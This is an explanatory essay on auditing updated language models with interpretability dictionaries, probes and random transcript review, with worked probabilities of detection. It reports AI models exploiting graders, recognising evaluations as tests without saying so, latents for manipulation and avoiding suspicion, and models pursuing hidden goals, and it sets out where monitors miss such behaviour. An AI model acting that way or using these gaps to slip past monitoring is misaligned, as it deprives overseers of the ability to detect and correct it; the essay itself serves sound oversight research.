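These experiments changed the text and kept the model fixed, so they don't show how well the method isolates what an update added. The residual on an updated model also contains old features. An auditor who has both versions could train the second dictionary on the updated model and run it on both. A latent that fires equally strongly in both probably represents an old feature. One that fires only in the updated model is worth examining, though it could be an old feature that has become active on new text.

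For an update aimed at one domain, this seems to be the best use of a limited budget. The old labels remain available, the new latents are few enough to read, and the text can come from the training that produced the update. An outside auditor may not have that text or the earlier version of the model, though some now do. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that outside assessors get access to model checkpoints and training data where an evaluation needs them. Goodfire, one of the four assessors, will study the models' internals.

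### Domain dictionaries and full rebuilds

A dictionary trained on one domain can use all of its latents for that domain. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. Their dictionaries explained about 15 to 20% more variance than Google's general ones. They also left less error that could be predicted linearly, where features without a latent would mostly appear. Their latents included one for taste sensations and one for infectious mononucleosis.

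About 94% of the examples came from a single collection of medical entrance-exam questions, and the researchers put all the text into a uniform format. The results may therefore apply more to exam questions than to medicine in general. But the same narrowness could help an auditor. If a feature is active on one in 100,000 tokens of general text but one in 1,000 tokens of transcripts from a coding environment, it would be active 50,000 times in 50 million tokens of transcripts, compared with 500 times in the same amount of general text.

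A domain dictionary used a twentieth as much text as Koriagin's add-on, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say which method is more efficient. All the domain dictionary's latents need new labels and have no connection to the old ones. The auditor also has to guess the right domain. If a model learned to exploit graders on coding tasks and also does so in customer service, a coding dictionary might detect this, but a medical dictionary probably wouldn't.

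Rebuilding the whole dictionary ensures that it is trained on the right version of the model, but it can still miss some of what the model has learned, as the new dictionary did in the reward-model audit. O'Neill and colleagues also cite research in which dictionaries trained on the same model and data learned substantially different features because they started from different random values. A rebuild is most worthwhile when the old dictionary fits badly everywhere or when many later audits will use the new one. The developer should include text from the update's own training, or the new dictionary may have the same gap as the old one.

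### What partial tools still add

A tool with low coverage can be worth running because an alarm is more informative than the absence of one. At 20% coverage, an alarm raises the probability of a bad goal from 10% to 33%, while no alarm lowers it only to 8.4%. These figures assume the false-alarm rate is still 5%. If drift has raised that rate to 20%, an alarm raises the probability to only 16%, which is another reason to retest the tool before using it.

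In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an imperfect tool gave a useful warning. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, natural language autoencoders indicated that the model recognised more than 5% of its tests as tests in 10 of 16 evaluations. In most of the evaluations, the model's visible reasoning almost never mentioned this. The tool often invents details, but here it pointed to something that someone reading only the transcripts would have missed. However, Barez and colleagues cite results in which current internal tools, such as activation oracles, gave auditing agents no clear advantage over testing behaviour alone.

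A common argument for relying on interpretability tools is that a deceptive model can easily give the right answers but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he writes that it overlooks equally deep problems with interpretability. The methods make errors, there is no ground truth to compare them with, and it is hard to prove with them that deception is absent. Nanda (2025) still wants them as one of several safeguards, because methods that read only a model's outputs have serious weaknesses too.

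A portfolio of tools helps most when the tools miss different things. Suppose two tools each cover 20% of possible bad goals and their errors are otherwise independent. If both find nothing, the probability of a bad goal is 8.2% when they cover the same 20%, barely lower than after one tool finds nothing, and 6.7% when they cover separate parts. Two dictionaries trained on the same old model and text are probably more like the first case, while a dictionary and a review of transcripts are closer to the second.

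Laboratories already reuse tools to some extent, but they don't rely on them alone. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a dictionary trained on a snapshot from post-training, with example latents for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. Any training after that snapshot counts as an update here, even though it belongs to the same release.

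Reuse is easiest to justify when a probe has a known target, as many probes in practical use do. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind that use probes to screen conversations and pass suspicious ones to a language model. Anthropic's system is meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind's is meant to detect help with cyberattacks, but neither was designed to detect a model pursuing a goal of its own.

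Monitoring for such goals is becoming more urgent because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

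OpenAI uses activation probes as a first filter and also sends a random sample of unflagged traffic for review, according to Diario TI's news report *OpenAI*. The random sample doesn't depend on the probes, so it can catch behaviour they miss. If reviewers see a random 5% of unflagged transcripts and a bad behaviour appears in 60 of them, the chance that at least one reaches a reviewer is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If it appears in only 5, the chance is about 23%. Reviewers must still recognise the behaviour, which is hardest when the model has written nothing about it.
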